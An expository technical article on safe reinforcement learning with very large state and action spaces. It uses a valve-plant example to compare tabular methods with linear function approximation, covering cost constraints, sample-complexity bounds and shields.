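# Function approximation in safe reinforcement learning with very large state and action spaces

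## What does safe reinforcement learning try to achieve, and when is a state or action space very large?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the harm the agent may do, while it is learning or once it is in use. Researchers have applied it to robots, self-driving cars, power grids, drug dosing and chemical plants, where a single bad action can be irreversible.

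In many of these settings, there are too many possible situations for the agent to keep a separate record of each. It instead uses a function approximator, a model with comparatively few adjustable numbers that applies what the agent has learned in some situations to others it has never met. This makes learning feasible, but it also means that the agent may be guessing how dangerous an action is.

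### States, actions and rewards

For example, a plant might have 20 valves, each open or closed. Open valves let product through, which the operator wants, but they also add pressure to a shared pipe, and the total pressure must stay below a limit. At each step the agent can switch one valve or do nothing, so it has 21 actions.

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state of the plant is a list of which valves are open. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after a given action. For example, if valves sometimes stick, the command to switch valve 7 might work with probability 0.98 and otherwise leave the plant unchanged. The reward is a number received after each step, here the amount of product delivered.

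The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the state contains everything that helps to predict what comes next, so the earlier history adds nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats this as a matter of how the engineer describes the problem. For example, if the pressure in the plant depended on how long each valve had been open, a list of open valves would be an incomplete state, and the engineer would have to add the timings.

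A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of the plant is called an episode. The horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count, for instance 1,000 steps in an episode. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 3.5.

The Q-function of a policy, Q(s, a), is the expected future reward of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. An agent that had the correct Q-values of the best policy could maximize its expected future reward just by picking the action with the largest Q-value in each state.

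Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates those values from experience. After each step the agent applies this rule, in which r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state and α is a learning rate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose valves 1 to 6 are open and the agent switches valve 7. Its current estimate for that action in that state is 5. The step brings a reward of 2, and the largest of the 21 estimates in the new state is 6. With γ = 0.9, this step gives a value of 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4, 2.4 more than the old estimate. With α = 0.1, the agent raises its estimate by a tenth of that difference, from 5 to 5.24. The 6 is itself an estimate, so any error in it carries into the new value.

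### Adding a cost

Nothing so far keeps the pressure down. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, the cost, which records harm at each step, and a cost limit d. In the plant the cost can be 1 on every step with too much pressure and 0 on every other step. The task is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost. The definition in Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allows several costs, each with its own limit. A second cost for the plant might count valve switches, to limit wear.

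Safe reinforcement learning sets a limit on the total cost, although it would be simpler to subtract a weighted cost from the reward and run ordinary reinforcement learning. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that the simpler method requires someone to tune the weight, and that no particular weight guarantees a total cost below the limit. A limit also suits many real hazards better than a weighted penalty does. Once the pressure is safely under the pipe's rating, lowering it further makes the plant no safer, but an agent penalized for pressure may still give up product to lower it.

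An ordinary discounted MDP always has, under standard assumptions, a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state, but in a CMDP the best policy may have to be random. Suppose there are only two ways of running the plant: a bold one with a reward of 100 per episode and an expected cost of 40, and a cautious one with a reward of 60 and an expected cost of 10. If the limit on expected cost is 25, the bold way exceeds it. Choosing each way with probability one half gives an average reward of 80 and an expected cost of 25, which meets the limit and earns more than the cautious way alone.

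### Four demands that share the name of safety

An operator might not call that policy safe, because it runs the plant in the bold way in half of its episodes. The CMDP's constraint is only one of four demands people make of a safe agent.

A CMDP sets **a limit on average cost**, which still allows some episodes to have a very high cost. In an example from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), the limit is 25, and a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within the limit, although the cost in those 10 episodes is four times the limit. The limit only loosely bounds how often such episodes can occur. By Markov's inequality, a cost that is never negative and averages 25 can reach 100 in up to a quarter of all episodes.

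**A limit in every episode** requires the total cost to stay at or below d with probability 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists this problem separately from the average limit. In the plant example, an agent that may spend at most 25 steps above the pressure limit needs to track how many it has used. One way to do this is to add the remaining allowance to the state. The allowance can take 26 values, from 25 down to 0, so this multiplies the number of states by 26.

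Some safety requirements are stricter than a limit on average cost but looser than a limit on every episode. Tetteh and Fleming limit the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which is 100 in their example. Another requirement caps the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step. Wachi and colleagues note that this probability never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. An ordinary CMDP that limits the expected number (undiscounted) to 0.01 therefore keeps the probability at or below 1%.

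**No unsafe step at all** is the natural requirement when a single lapse could be disastrous. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of pressure limits in industrial plants, where exceeding the limit even once may cause an explosion. A limit on average cost does not guarantee this, because a policy can meet the limit in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from this problem. With the plant's 0-or-1 cost, however, the three requirements are equivalent when d = 0, because a nonnegative total can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1. The distinctions matter when the operator tolerates some harm, or when the agent meets its limit only approximately.

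**No unwanted side effects** differs from the other three requirements, which all assume that someone has specified the cost function. An agent that kept the pressure low by venting product into a nearby stream would satisfy all three.

In safe reinforcement learning, some researchers use "violation" to mean a single unsafe event, such as one step with too much pressure, while others use it to mean the amount by which total cost exceeds its limit.

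### During training and afterwards

Each of these demands can apply only to the finished policy, or to every policy the agent tries during training. The two cases differ largely because the agent explores during training. It has to try an action to learn its value, and a common rule makes it act at random on a small share of steps, which the finished policy doesn't need to do. If that share is 10%, an episode of 1,000 steps contains about 100 random actions, any of which may push the pressure over the limit.

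Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the stronger requirement as J_C(π_n) ≤ d for every episode n, where π_n is the policy the agent uses in that episode. They note that many CMDP algorithms meet the limit only after learning has converged. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets an even stricter requirement, that constraints hold with probability 1 even during training.

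One way to avoid harm during training is to train the agent entirely inside a learned simulator, where its mistakes hurt nobody. Several of the methods in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) do this. The safety of the finished policy then depends on the simulator's accuracy. For example, if a simulator of an industrial plant predicts too low a pressure for some valve setting, the policy may use that setting in the real plant when it is unsafe.

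Training on real equipment requires some prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues argue that nobody can certify any policy as safe, including the first one, without assumptions about how the system behaves. They therefore assume that the agent starts with enough knowledge to identify at least one safe policy. For the plant, that policy could be to leave all the valves closed, which delivers no product but gives the agent a starting point.

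Designers also have tools for steering the agent. Reward shaping adds an extra term to the reward to guide learning. An action mask marks which actions the agent may take in the current state, so the policy cannot pick the others. A shield checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is too risky. Because a shield can act both during and after learning, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) treats safety while learning and the safety of the resulting policy as separate questions.

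### Combinatorial size

The plant has 2^20 = 1,048,576 states because each of its 20 valves can be in either of two positions. In general, n on/off parts give 2^n states, so each added part doubles the number. Thirty valves give more than a billion states, and 300 give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The number grows faster when parts have more than two settings. For example, six sensor readings, each sorted into 20 bins, give 64 million combinations.

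A space has combinatorial size when its elements have short descriptions but there are enormously many of them. A state of the valve plant, for example, fits in 20 bits. An MDP whose states are lists of components like this is a factored MDP. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) has a similar example, in which an administrator looks after n computers. Each computer either works or has failed, and it is more likely to fail when its neighbours have failed.

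When one action consists of several choices made at once, the number of actions is likewise the product of the number of options for each choice, as *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) includes the case of recommending a list of items. Filling five positions from a catalogue of 1,000 items gives 10^15 possible lists if items may repeat. Often only some combinations are allowed, and these may depend on the state. *Latent Spherical Flow Policy for Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions* (2026) defines each action as a string of zeros and ones and gives each state its own set of allowed strings.

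The large version of the valve plant has actions of this kind. The agent sets all 20 valves at once, so it chooses among 2^20 actions instead of 21, while the states stay the same. Each version is harder in one way. With 21 actions, moving to a setting that differs in 12 valves takes at least 12 steps and passes through at least 11 other settings, any of which may have too much pressure. With 2^20 actions, the agent can make the same change in one step, but it has over a million actions to compare at every step.

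### What a table stores and what an approximator stores

A tabular method stores and learns a separate number for every state, or for every state-action pair. For the plant with 21 actions, a table of Q-values has 2^20 × 21 = 22,020,096 entries. For the large version, it has 2^40, about 1.1 trillion. An agent that also predicts future cost needs a second table of the same size. The Q-learning update worked out above changes only one entry, from 5 to 5.24. It does not change the estimate for switching valve 7 when valves 1 to 5 are open, although that situation is nearly identical.

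A function approximator has far fewer parameters than there are states, and computes each value from features of the state. The simplest choice for the plant is a linear model. Let x_i be 1 if valve i is open and 0 if it is closed, and give each action its own weights:

Q(s, a) = w_a,0 + w_a,1 x_1 + … + w_a,20 x_20

That is 21 weights for each of 21 actions, or 441 numbers instead of 22 million. A small neural network with 20 inputs, one layer of 64 units and 21 outputs has 2,709 parameters. For the large version, a network can take the present and proposed valve settings together as 40 inputs and return a single value, which needs 2,689 parameters with the same 64 units. The network then takes very little storage, but the agent still has to find the best of a million proposed settings.

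Because the states share these parameters, an update made in one state also changes the estimates for others. In the linear model, the update after switching valve 7 raises the constant w_7,0 and the weights for the six open valves, which raises the estimate for switching valve 7 in all 1,048,576 states. This is probably desirable for the state with valves 1 to 5 open. In half of all states, however, valve 7 is already open and switching it would close it, so the update raises the estimate for the opposite operation without any evidence.

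## Why do tabular methods fail in large discrete environments?

For the valve plant with 21 actions, filling a table with accurate values is harder than storing it. Learning those values takes far more experience than a real plant can supply, and some of that experience consists of accidents. The table fits easily in memory, although lack of memory is the usual explanation for why tabular methods fail. At four bytes per number, the 22 million Q-values take up 88 MB, and a second table for predicted cost brings the total to 176 MB.

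### Memory

Memory does eventually run out. With 30 valves, still switched one at a time, a table of Q-values has 33 billion entries and takes up 133 GB, which a large server can hold. The large version has 1.1 trillion entries and takes up 4.4 TB. If any combination of 40 valves can be switched at once, the table has about 10^24 entries, more than any storage system could hold.

A program can postpone the problem by creating an entry only when the agent first tries that state-action pair. Memory use then depends on how long the agent has been running. At one step per second, an agent tries at most 31.5 million pairs in a year, and their Q-values take up 126 MB. In the large version of the plant, however, more than 99.99% of the pairs still have no entry, and the agent has no information about them.

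### The amount of experience

At one step per second, trying every state-action pair once would take at least 255 days in the small plant and about 35,000 years in the large version. In practice it would take longer, because the agent can't jump straight to states it hasn't visited.

One trial per pair is also too few when outcomes are random. If each valve sticks with probability 0.02, as before, estimating that probability with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 200 trials, so 20 valves need about 4,000. A tabular method that estimates transition probabilities needs about 4 billion, because it estimates each valve's probability separately in each of the million states, even though the valve is the same in all of them.

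The sample complexity of a problem is the amount of experience an algorithm needs to return, with high probability, a policy close to the best one. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study a tabular CMDP in which the agent learns only by running episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs

S A H³ / ε² episodes if the operator tolerates small violations, and

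S A H⁵ / (ε² ζ²) episodes if the operator tolerates none.

In this section, a violation is the amount by which a policy's expected total cost exceeds the cost limit. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the number of steps in an episode. Reward and cost both lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so neither total can exceed H. The error ε is how far the returned policy's expected reward per episode may fall short of that of the best policy that meets the limit. If the operator tolerates small violations, ε is also the largest violation allowed.

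The remaining symbol, ζ, is the Slater constant. It is the gap between the cost limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve:

ζ = d − min J_C(π).

If the limit is 10 over-pressure steps per episode, and keeping all the valves closed causes none, then ζ = 10. If the safest policy caused 9 such steps, ζ would be 1, and the bound for zero violations would be 100 times larger. With a limit of 0, ζ is also 0 and the bound is infinite, so it gives no guarantee to an operator who wants no unsafe steps.

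The table below gives the figures for episodes of 100 steps with ε = ζ = 10.

| Plant | State-action pairs | Memory | Episodes, small violations tolerated | Episodes, no violation tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 valves, one switched per step | 2.2 × 10^7 | 88 MB | 2.2 × 10^11 | 2.2 × 10^13 |
| 30 valves, one switched per step | 3.3 × 10^10 | 133 GB | 3.3 × 10^14 | 3.3 × 10^16 |
| 20 valves, all set at once | 1.1 × 10^12 | 4.4 TB | 1.1 × 10^16 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
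| 40 valves, all set at once | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^12 TB | 1.2 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^30 |

Even the smallest figure, 2.2 × 10^11 episodes, would take about 700,000 years at one step per second. Each added valve doubles S. It also doubles A if the agent sets all the valves at once, in which case the number of episodes quadruples.

Zero violation requires more data because it needs a safety margin. The algorithm's cost estimates contain errors, so it has to use a stricter limit, d − Δ, to guarantee that it meets the limit d. This can reduce reward by up to ΔH/ζ per episode, so Δ has to be small. Liu and colleagues set it to ζε/(2H), which is 0.5 here. When the operator tolerates small violations, the corresponding allowance is ε/2, or 5. Zero violation therefore requires cost estimates about ten times as accurate, which takes about a hundred times as much data.

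A better tabular algorithm would not help much. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives SAH³/ε² as the best possible rate for tabular problems without constraints, so a constraint that allows small violations adds almost nothing to the data requirement. For zero violations, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves a lower bound of order SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²), which holds even if the learner has a simulator that it can start from any state with any action.

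Their results count single transitions instead of episodes and assume that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode, as the plant's do. Liu and colleagues let them change at every step, which makes the problem harder. With γ = 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps, the figures for the small plant are again 2.2 × 10^11 and 2.2 × 10^13, but they now count single transitions. A simulator running a million steps per second would produce them in about two and a half days and 255 days. A good simulator can thus make a table feasible for the small plant. For the large version, even the bound for small violations would take about 350 years at that speed.

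All this assumes that the operator knows ζ. Vaswani and colleagues show that the learner can estimate it to within a factor of 2, but in the small plant this takes about another 2.2 × 10^11 transitions.

Sample bounds for other kinds of safety requirement also depend on S and A. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the simulator algorithm to several cost limits. With m limits, the bound grows by a factor of m if the operator tolerates small violations and by m³ if not. Adding a limit on valve wear to the limit on pressure raises m from one to two, which would make the bound for zero violations eight times larger.

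Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, limit the probability of a high-cost run instead of the average cost. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow in proportion to S × A even when each action has at most two possible outcomes. The small plant meets this condition, since its valve either moves or sticks. One part of their lower bound is SA/((1−γ)ρ²), where ρ is a safety margin in the probability of a high-cost run. With γ = 0.99 and a margin of one percentage point, that is again about 2 × 10^13 samples for the small plant.

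These lower bounds describe the hardest problems of a given size, and the valve plant is surely not one of them. Each valve behaves in much the same way whatever the others are doing. But a tabular method doesn't use this regularity, so its designer can't guarantee anything better than the worst case.

### Learning about danger by causing it

A table's inability to generalise is a more serious problem for cost than for reward. Suppose each open valve adds one unit of pressure and the pipe can withstand 12 units. There are 125,970 settings with exactly 12 valves open, and in each the agent can open any of the other 8, so 1,007,760 state-action pairs push the pressure over the limit. A person who noticed that the number of open valves matters could infer the rule from a handful of accidents. An agent that learns from a table alone, with no pairs marked as dangerous in advance, has to cause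 at least one accident for each dangerous pair it rules out, so it would need over a million accidents to rule out all of them.

How a tabular agent treats untried state-action pairs depends on the table's initial values. If every predicted cost starts at zero, an untried pair looks safe and the agent may try it. If every predicted cost starts high, the agent avoids untried pairs, so its predictions for them never improve. For example, an agent that started with all the valves closed would never open them. A designer could mark the dangerous pairs beforehand, but would have to know already which ones they are.

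An agent that settles early on one way of running the plant will try few of the million dangerous state-action pairs. The table contains no evidence about the rest, and a stuck valve or an operator's intervention can put the plant in a state where the agent has never acted.

This problem remains despite the zero-violation guarantee in Liu and colleagues, which covers only the policy returned at the end. That policy is a random mixture of all the policies used in training, some of which may exceed the limit. During training, the algorithm by design underestimates the cost of state-action pairs it has rarely tried, so that it explores them.

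*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) isolates the problem in a simple model. Some actions are invalid, and taking one sends the agent to a state that it can't leave and that gives no reward for the rest of the episode. Each attempt shows with certainty whether the action was valid, so the agent never has to repeat a mistake. In the paper's hardest case, only one action is valid in the starting state, and the agent's description of the actions amounts to a table. The agent can do no better than try the actions in random order, which means an average of 10 mistakes before it finds the valid one among 21 actions, and about 524,000 among 2^20. Informative features would cap the number of mistakes at the number of features.

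### How much data a learned shield needs

A shield could prevent many of these accidents, but a shield that has to learn the plant's behaviour needs data as well. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, analyse one that judges each action by the estimated probability of later harm. Their safety guarantee for a shield that learns the transition probabilities requires the agent to visit every state-action pair about

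(H*/ε′)² S

times, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. Here H* is the number of steps within which a dangerous action must reveal itself, and ε′ is the tolerated error in the estimated probability of harm. With H* = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, the first factor is a million. The small plant has about a million states, so every pair needs about 10^12 visits. All 22 million pairs together need about 2 × 10^19.

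The factor S appears because the proof requires an accurate estimate of the whole distribution over next states, and in general any state could come next. Knowing that each action in the plant has at most two outcomes would remove most of that factor, leaving about a million visits per state-action pair, or 2 × 10^13 in total.

In practice, shields can work with much less data than the theorem requires, at least in small environments. Goodall and Belardinelli tested theirs on tabular problems with 20 to 8,124 states. The smallest problem was to keep a data buffer from running empty, with a target of staying safe in 96% of episodes. A shield that learned the transition probabilities stayed safe in 98.5% of episodes, and one that learned the risk of each action directly stayed safe in 96.1%.

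The largest problem was a small Pacman game with a safety target of 99%. The shield that learned the risk directly kept 89.4% of episodes safe. The one that learned the transition probabilities reached 98.4%, but the agent collected the food in only about 6% of episodes. When given the true transition probabilities, the shield kept 99.7% of episodes safe and the agent nearly always got the food. This suggests that the weak point was learning from limited data. Pacman differs from the buffer in more than size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of states. The valve plant has 129 times as many states as this game.

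### Exact planning also needs every state

If the operator instead knows all the transition probabilities, there is nothing to learn. An exact method can then compute the best policy for a CMDP by linear programming, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints.

The variables of the linear programme are the occupancies x(s, a). Each is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these numbers, as Lu and Yi point out. With c(s, a) as the cost of a pair and μ(s′) as the probability of starting in state s′, the programme is:

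maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d,

Σ_a x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′,

and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

The equation for each state s′ requires the agent to act there as often as it starts or arrives there. The solution gives the policy directly. If the occupancies of two actions in a state are 3 and 1, the policy picks the first action there with probability 3/4. The programme can therefore produce random policies, such as the even mixture of bold and cautious operation.

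The programme avoids comparing policies one by one, but it still has a variable for every state-action pair. *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes it as feasible only where a computer can enumerate all the pairs. The small plant gives 22 million variables and just over a million constraints, but each variable appears in only a few constraints, so a specialised solver might be able to solve it. The large version has 1.1 trillion variables.

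Model checking has the same difficulty. A probabilistic model checker takes a complete transition model and computes the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. Goodall and Belardinelli note that the work grows polynomially with the number of states. The number of states, however, doubles with each valve. Rules that depend on history multiply it further, as the remaining allowance of over-pressure steps did. In Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments, the agent with exact checking at every decision ran at about 1,300 steps per second in the buffer problem and 250 in the Pacman game.

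A checker can estimate the risk from simulated runs instead, and the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of states. For an error of 0.01 and 99% confidence, the formula in *RECREG* gives about 106,000 runs for each action checked. The simulation still needs an accurate model of every state the runs pass through, and a tabular method has to learn each part of that model separately.

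### Where tables remain the right choice

Tables are still the best option when the problem is small and the operator needs an exact guarantee. A computer can check every entry, and an error in one entry does not directly alter the others. With known transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy that meets the cost limit, and a model checker can compute that policy's probability of harm.

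Sometimes an engineer can make a large problem small enough for a table. If all 20 valves are identical, only the number of open valves matters. The plant then has 21 states and three useful actions (open a valve, close one or do nothing), so the table needs 63 entries and the linear programme has 63 variables. The bound for learning with small violations falls from 2.2 × 10^11 episodes to 630,000.

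This simplification is exact only if the valves are identical. Suppose one valve adds two units of pressure and the others add one. Some settings with 12 open valves are then safe and others are not, and the engineer can't tell which from the count alone. The engineer can keep the guarantee by treating every valve as if it added two units, but this would limit the agent to 6 open valves, although the pipe could safely take 12 of the weaker ones. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, designers of traditional shields often build their simplified models in this pessimistic way.

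## What does a function approximator gain, and under what assumptions is the gain proved?

Counting open valves shrinks the table only if all the valves are identical. A function approximator can rely on a weaker assumption, such as that each valve adds its own fixed amount of pressure regardless of how the others are set. An agent can then learn one weight per valve from a few dozen settings and use the weights to predict the pressure for a million. Researchers have proved guarantees for this kind of learning, covering both safety and reward, mostly for linear models. The valve plant meets only some of the assumptions behind those proofs.

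### How one update reaches states the agent has never visited

A linear model writes the Q-function as a weighted sum of d features:

Q(s, a) = w_1 φ_1(s, a) + … + w_d φ_d(s, a)

From here to the end of the section, d is the number of features, and b is the cost limit.

The linear model described earlier had separate weights for each action, so an update for opening valve 7 also changed the estimate for closing it. Describing each action by its intended valve setting works better. One feature always equals 1, and each valve has a feature that equals 1 if the action would leave that valve open and 0 if not. These 21 features work equally well for the large version of the plant, because its million actions are also valve settings.

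If a step suggests a value δ higher than the old estimate, the agent changes every weight by

w_i ← w_i + α δ φ_i(s, a).

In the earlier example, valves 1 to 6 were open, the agent opened valve 7, and δ was 2.4. The constant feature and the features for valves 1 to 7 all equal 1. With α = 0.0125, each of their eight weights rises by 0.0125 × 2.4 = 0.03, so the estimate rises by 8 × 0.03 = 0.24, from 5 to 5.24, as it did in the table.

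Every other estimate rises by 0.03 for each of these features it shares. The estimate for opening valve 7 when only valves 1 to 5 are open shares seven of them, so it rises by 0.21, although the agent has never been in that state. The estimate for opening valve 17 when valves 11 to 16 are open shares only the constant, so it rises by 0.03. The same arithmetic applies to a cost critic, so one accident raises the predicted cost of every similar setting.

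### How many accidents it takes to learn a safety rule

The clearest example of this gain is the masked MDP of Reboul and colleagues, in which an invalid action ends the useful part of an episode. They assume that an action is valid when a linear score, φ(s, a) · u, is positive. The agent doesn't know the weights u, but it observes the exact score after each attempt, whether or not the action was valid. In the plant, the score could be 12.5 minus the total pressure of the proposed setting. An accurate gauge shows the pressure, and a negative score triggers an emergency stop.

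Reboul and colleagues call a learner reasonable if it never takes an action that it could have worked out to be invalid. They prove that such a learner makes at most d invalid attempts, which is 21 in either version of the plant. A table amounts to one feature for every state-action pair, so its bound under the same theorem is |S||A| invalid attempts, or 22 million in the small plant.

In the proof, each attempt gives one linear equation in the 21 unknown weights. Suppose the agent has seen the scores with all valves closed, with only valve 1 open and with only valve 2 open. The score with both open must be the sum of the last two minus the first, so the agent can calculate it without trying that setting. It can do the same for any setting whose features are a linear combination of those it has already tried. An agent that makes these inferences can therefore make a mistake only when the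 features are not such a combination. This can happen at most 21 times, because 21 features allow only 21 independent directions.

The actual number of accidents may be much lower, because safe attempts also reveal scores. An agent that opens one valve at a time, closing each before opening the next, learns all 21 weights without an accident, provided no single valve overloads the pipe.

In the worst case, however, no algorithm can improve much on the theorem's guarantee. The hardest problem is the one described earlier, where the starting state has only one valid action and each of its d − 1 actions has a separate feature. Over T episodes of H steps, any algorithm loses at least (H/4) · min{T, d − 1} in expected reward on some problem of this kind. Reboul and colleagues' optimistic learner, which treats an action as valid until the evidence rules it out, never loses more than H · min{T,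 d}. With 21 features, 100 steps and at least 21 episodes, the lower bound is 500 and the upper bound is 2,100.

On easier problems, the timing of the agent's tests affects how much reward it loses. Reboul and colleagues give an example in which the agent can test the same doubtful actions either at the start of an episode or at the end. A failure at the start loses the whole episode's reward, while a failure at the end loses almost nothing. Their optimistic learner keeps testing at the start because it expects slightly more reward from an untried action there. A second algorithm, which plans where to test, reduces the loss from one that grows with d × H to one that grows with d + H. In the plant, this would mean trying doubtful settings on the last step of the day, which saves product but still exposes the pipe to excess pressure.

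The theorem depends on exact scores. If the operator saw only whether the emergency stop had tripped, each attempt would give an inequality instead of an equation, and the proof would fail. The proof also fails if the gauge is noisy, and Reboul and colleagues prove no result for that case. If each reading has a standard deviation of 1 unit, the agent needs about 16 readings to tell with reasonable confidence that a setting is half a unit over the limit.

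*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) analyses noisy readings in a simplified problem with one-step episodes. The agent fits the weights by least squares, so it can judge whether an action is unsafe only to within a confidence interval. It starts from a known safe policy and returns to it whenever it is too unsure. This happens in at most about d²/ξ² rounds, up to logarithmic factors, where ξ is the margin by which the safe policy meets the limit. With noise, the bound therefore grows with roughly d² instead of d and also depends on the safety margin, and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

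### Linear MDPs

The mistake bound uses only the score, so it holds however the valves behave. Guarantees about total reward and total cost also need assumptions about transitions. In a linear MDP, the agent has a list of d features with

r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_r,

c(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_c,

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′),

where μ(s′) is a list of d unknown numbers for each possible next state. Substituting these into the definition of the Q-function gives

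Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) · [ θ_r + γ Σ μ(s′) V(s′) ],

where V(s′) is the expected future reward from s′. The bracket doesn't depend on s or a, so the Q-function of every policy is exactly linear in the features. The agent has to estimate d numbers, however many states there are.

It can also measure its uncertainty about pairs it has never tried. The usual measure is

β(s, a) = √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) ),

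where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all past steps. If the agent has tried one direction n times, with features of length 1, β in that direction is 1/√(1 + n). A pair that the agent has never visited can therefore have low uncertainty, as long as its features resemble a combination of those it has seen.

The valve plant is not a linear MDP in any useful sense, because it would need at least as many features as its 1,048,576 states. When the agent does nothing, each state leads back to itself, so the states' distributions over next states are linearly independent. A linear MDP with d features allows at most d linearly independent distributions.

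Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, use a different definition, in which the transition features may depend on the next state as well:

P(s′ | s, a) = ψ(s, a, s′) · θ.

The small plant does fit this definition. Each valve has two features, one for moving as commanded and one for sticking, and the unknown weights are the probabilities of these outcomes. Doing nothing needs one more feature, so 20 valves need 41 features. Ding and colleagues point out that neither definition includes the other.

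### Regret, soft violation and hard violation

Most guarantees for linear models concern the whole of training. The regret after K episodes is the total reward the agent gave up by not using the best policy that meets the limit:

Regret(K) = Σ [ J_R(π*) − J_R(π_k) ],

where π_k is the policy in episode k and π* is the best permitted one. If regret grows in proportion to √K, the average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

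In the rest of this section, a violation is an excess of a policy's expected total cost over the limit. Researchers add up violations in two ways. With [x]₊ meaning x if it is positive and 0 otherwise,

soft violation = [ Σ (J_C(π_k) − b) ]₊

hard violation = Σ [ J_C(π_k) − b ]₊.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent alternates between the bold policy, with an expected cost of 40, and the cautious one, with an expected cost of 10. Each bold episode exceeds the limit by 15 and each cautious one stays 15 below it, so after 1,000 episodes the soft violation is zero and the hard violation is 7,500. Soft violation suits a budget such as wear on the valves, where a light day makes up for a heavy one, but it is a poor measure for a pipe that may burst. The 2026 paper *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* converts a soft guarantee into a hard one by updating the weight on safety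 using only positive estimated violations, so that cautious episodes don't offset bold ones.

Ding and colleagues proved one of the first guarantees for constrained problems with linear features. Their algorithm's regret and soft violation are both at most about d H³ √K. The agent may exceed the limit during training because it starts with no information about the constraint.

*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a bound of √(|S|³|A|H⁴K) for a tabular algorithm from 2020. Under that bound, it takes 2.4 × 10^25 episodes to bring the average loss down to 10 for the small plant with 100-step episodes. Comparing against this bound exaggerates the advantage of features, because tabular algorithms have since improved. The next table instead uses the previous section's tabular bound for small violations, SAH³/ε², and converts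 Ding and colleagues' result into the same terms, d²H⁶/ε². It sets H = 100 and ε = 10, and both bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Valves, one switched per step | Features | Episodes, linear bound | Episodes, tabular bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 2.2 × 10^11 |
| 30 | 61 | 3.7 × 10^13 | 3.3 × 10^14 |
| 40 | 81 | 6.6 × 10^13 | 4.5 × 10^17 |

For 20 valves, the linear guarantee is weaker than the tabular one because it depends on H⁶ instead of H³. But the linear bound grows much more slowly as valves are added. Ten more valves roughly double it, while they multiply the tabular bound by more than a thousand. None of these figures is practical for a real plant. The theory explains why the number of states need not matter, but it doesn't predict how much data an agent will use.

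### Meeting the limit in every episode

Kitamura and colleagues' main algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, has zero hard violation, meaning that with high probability every policy it uses in training meets the limit. Its regret still grows only as √K. The algorithm assumes a linear MDP and a known policy that meets the limit with a margin ξ. The paper states its constraint as a minimum on a "utility", which is a limit on cost with the sign reversed.

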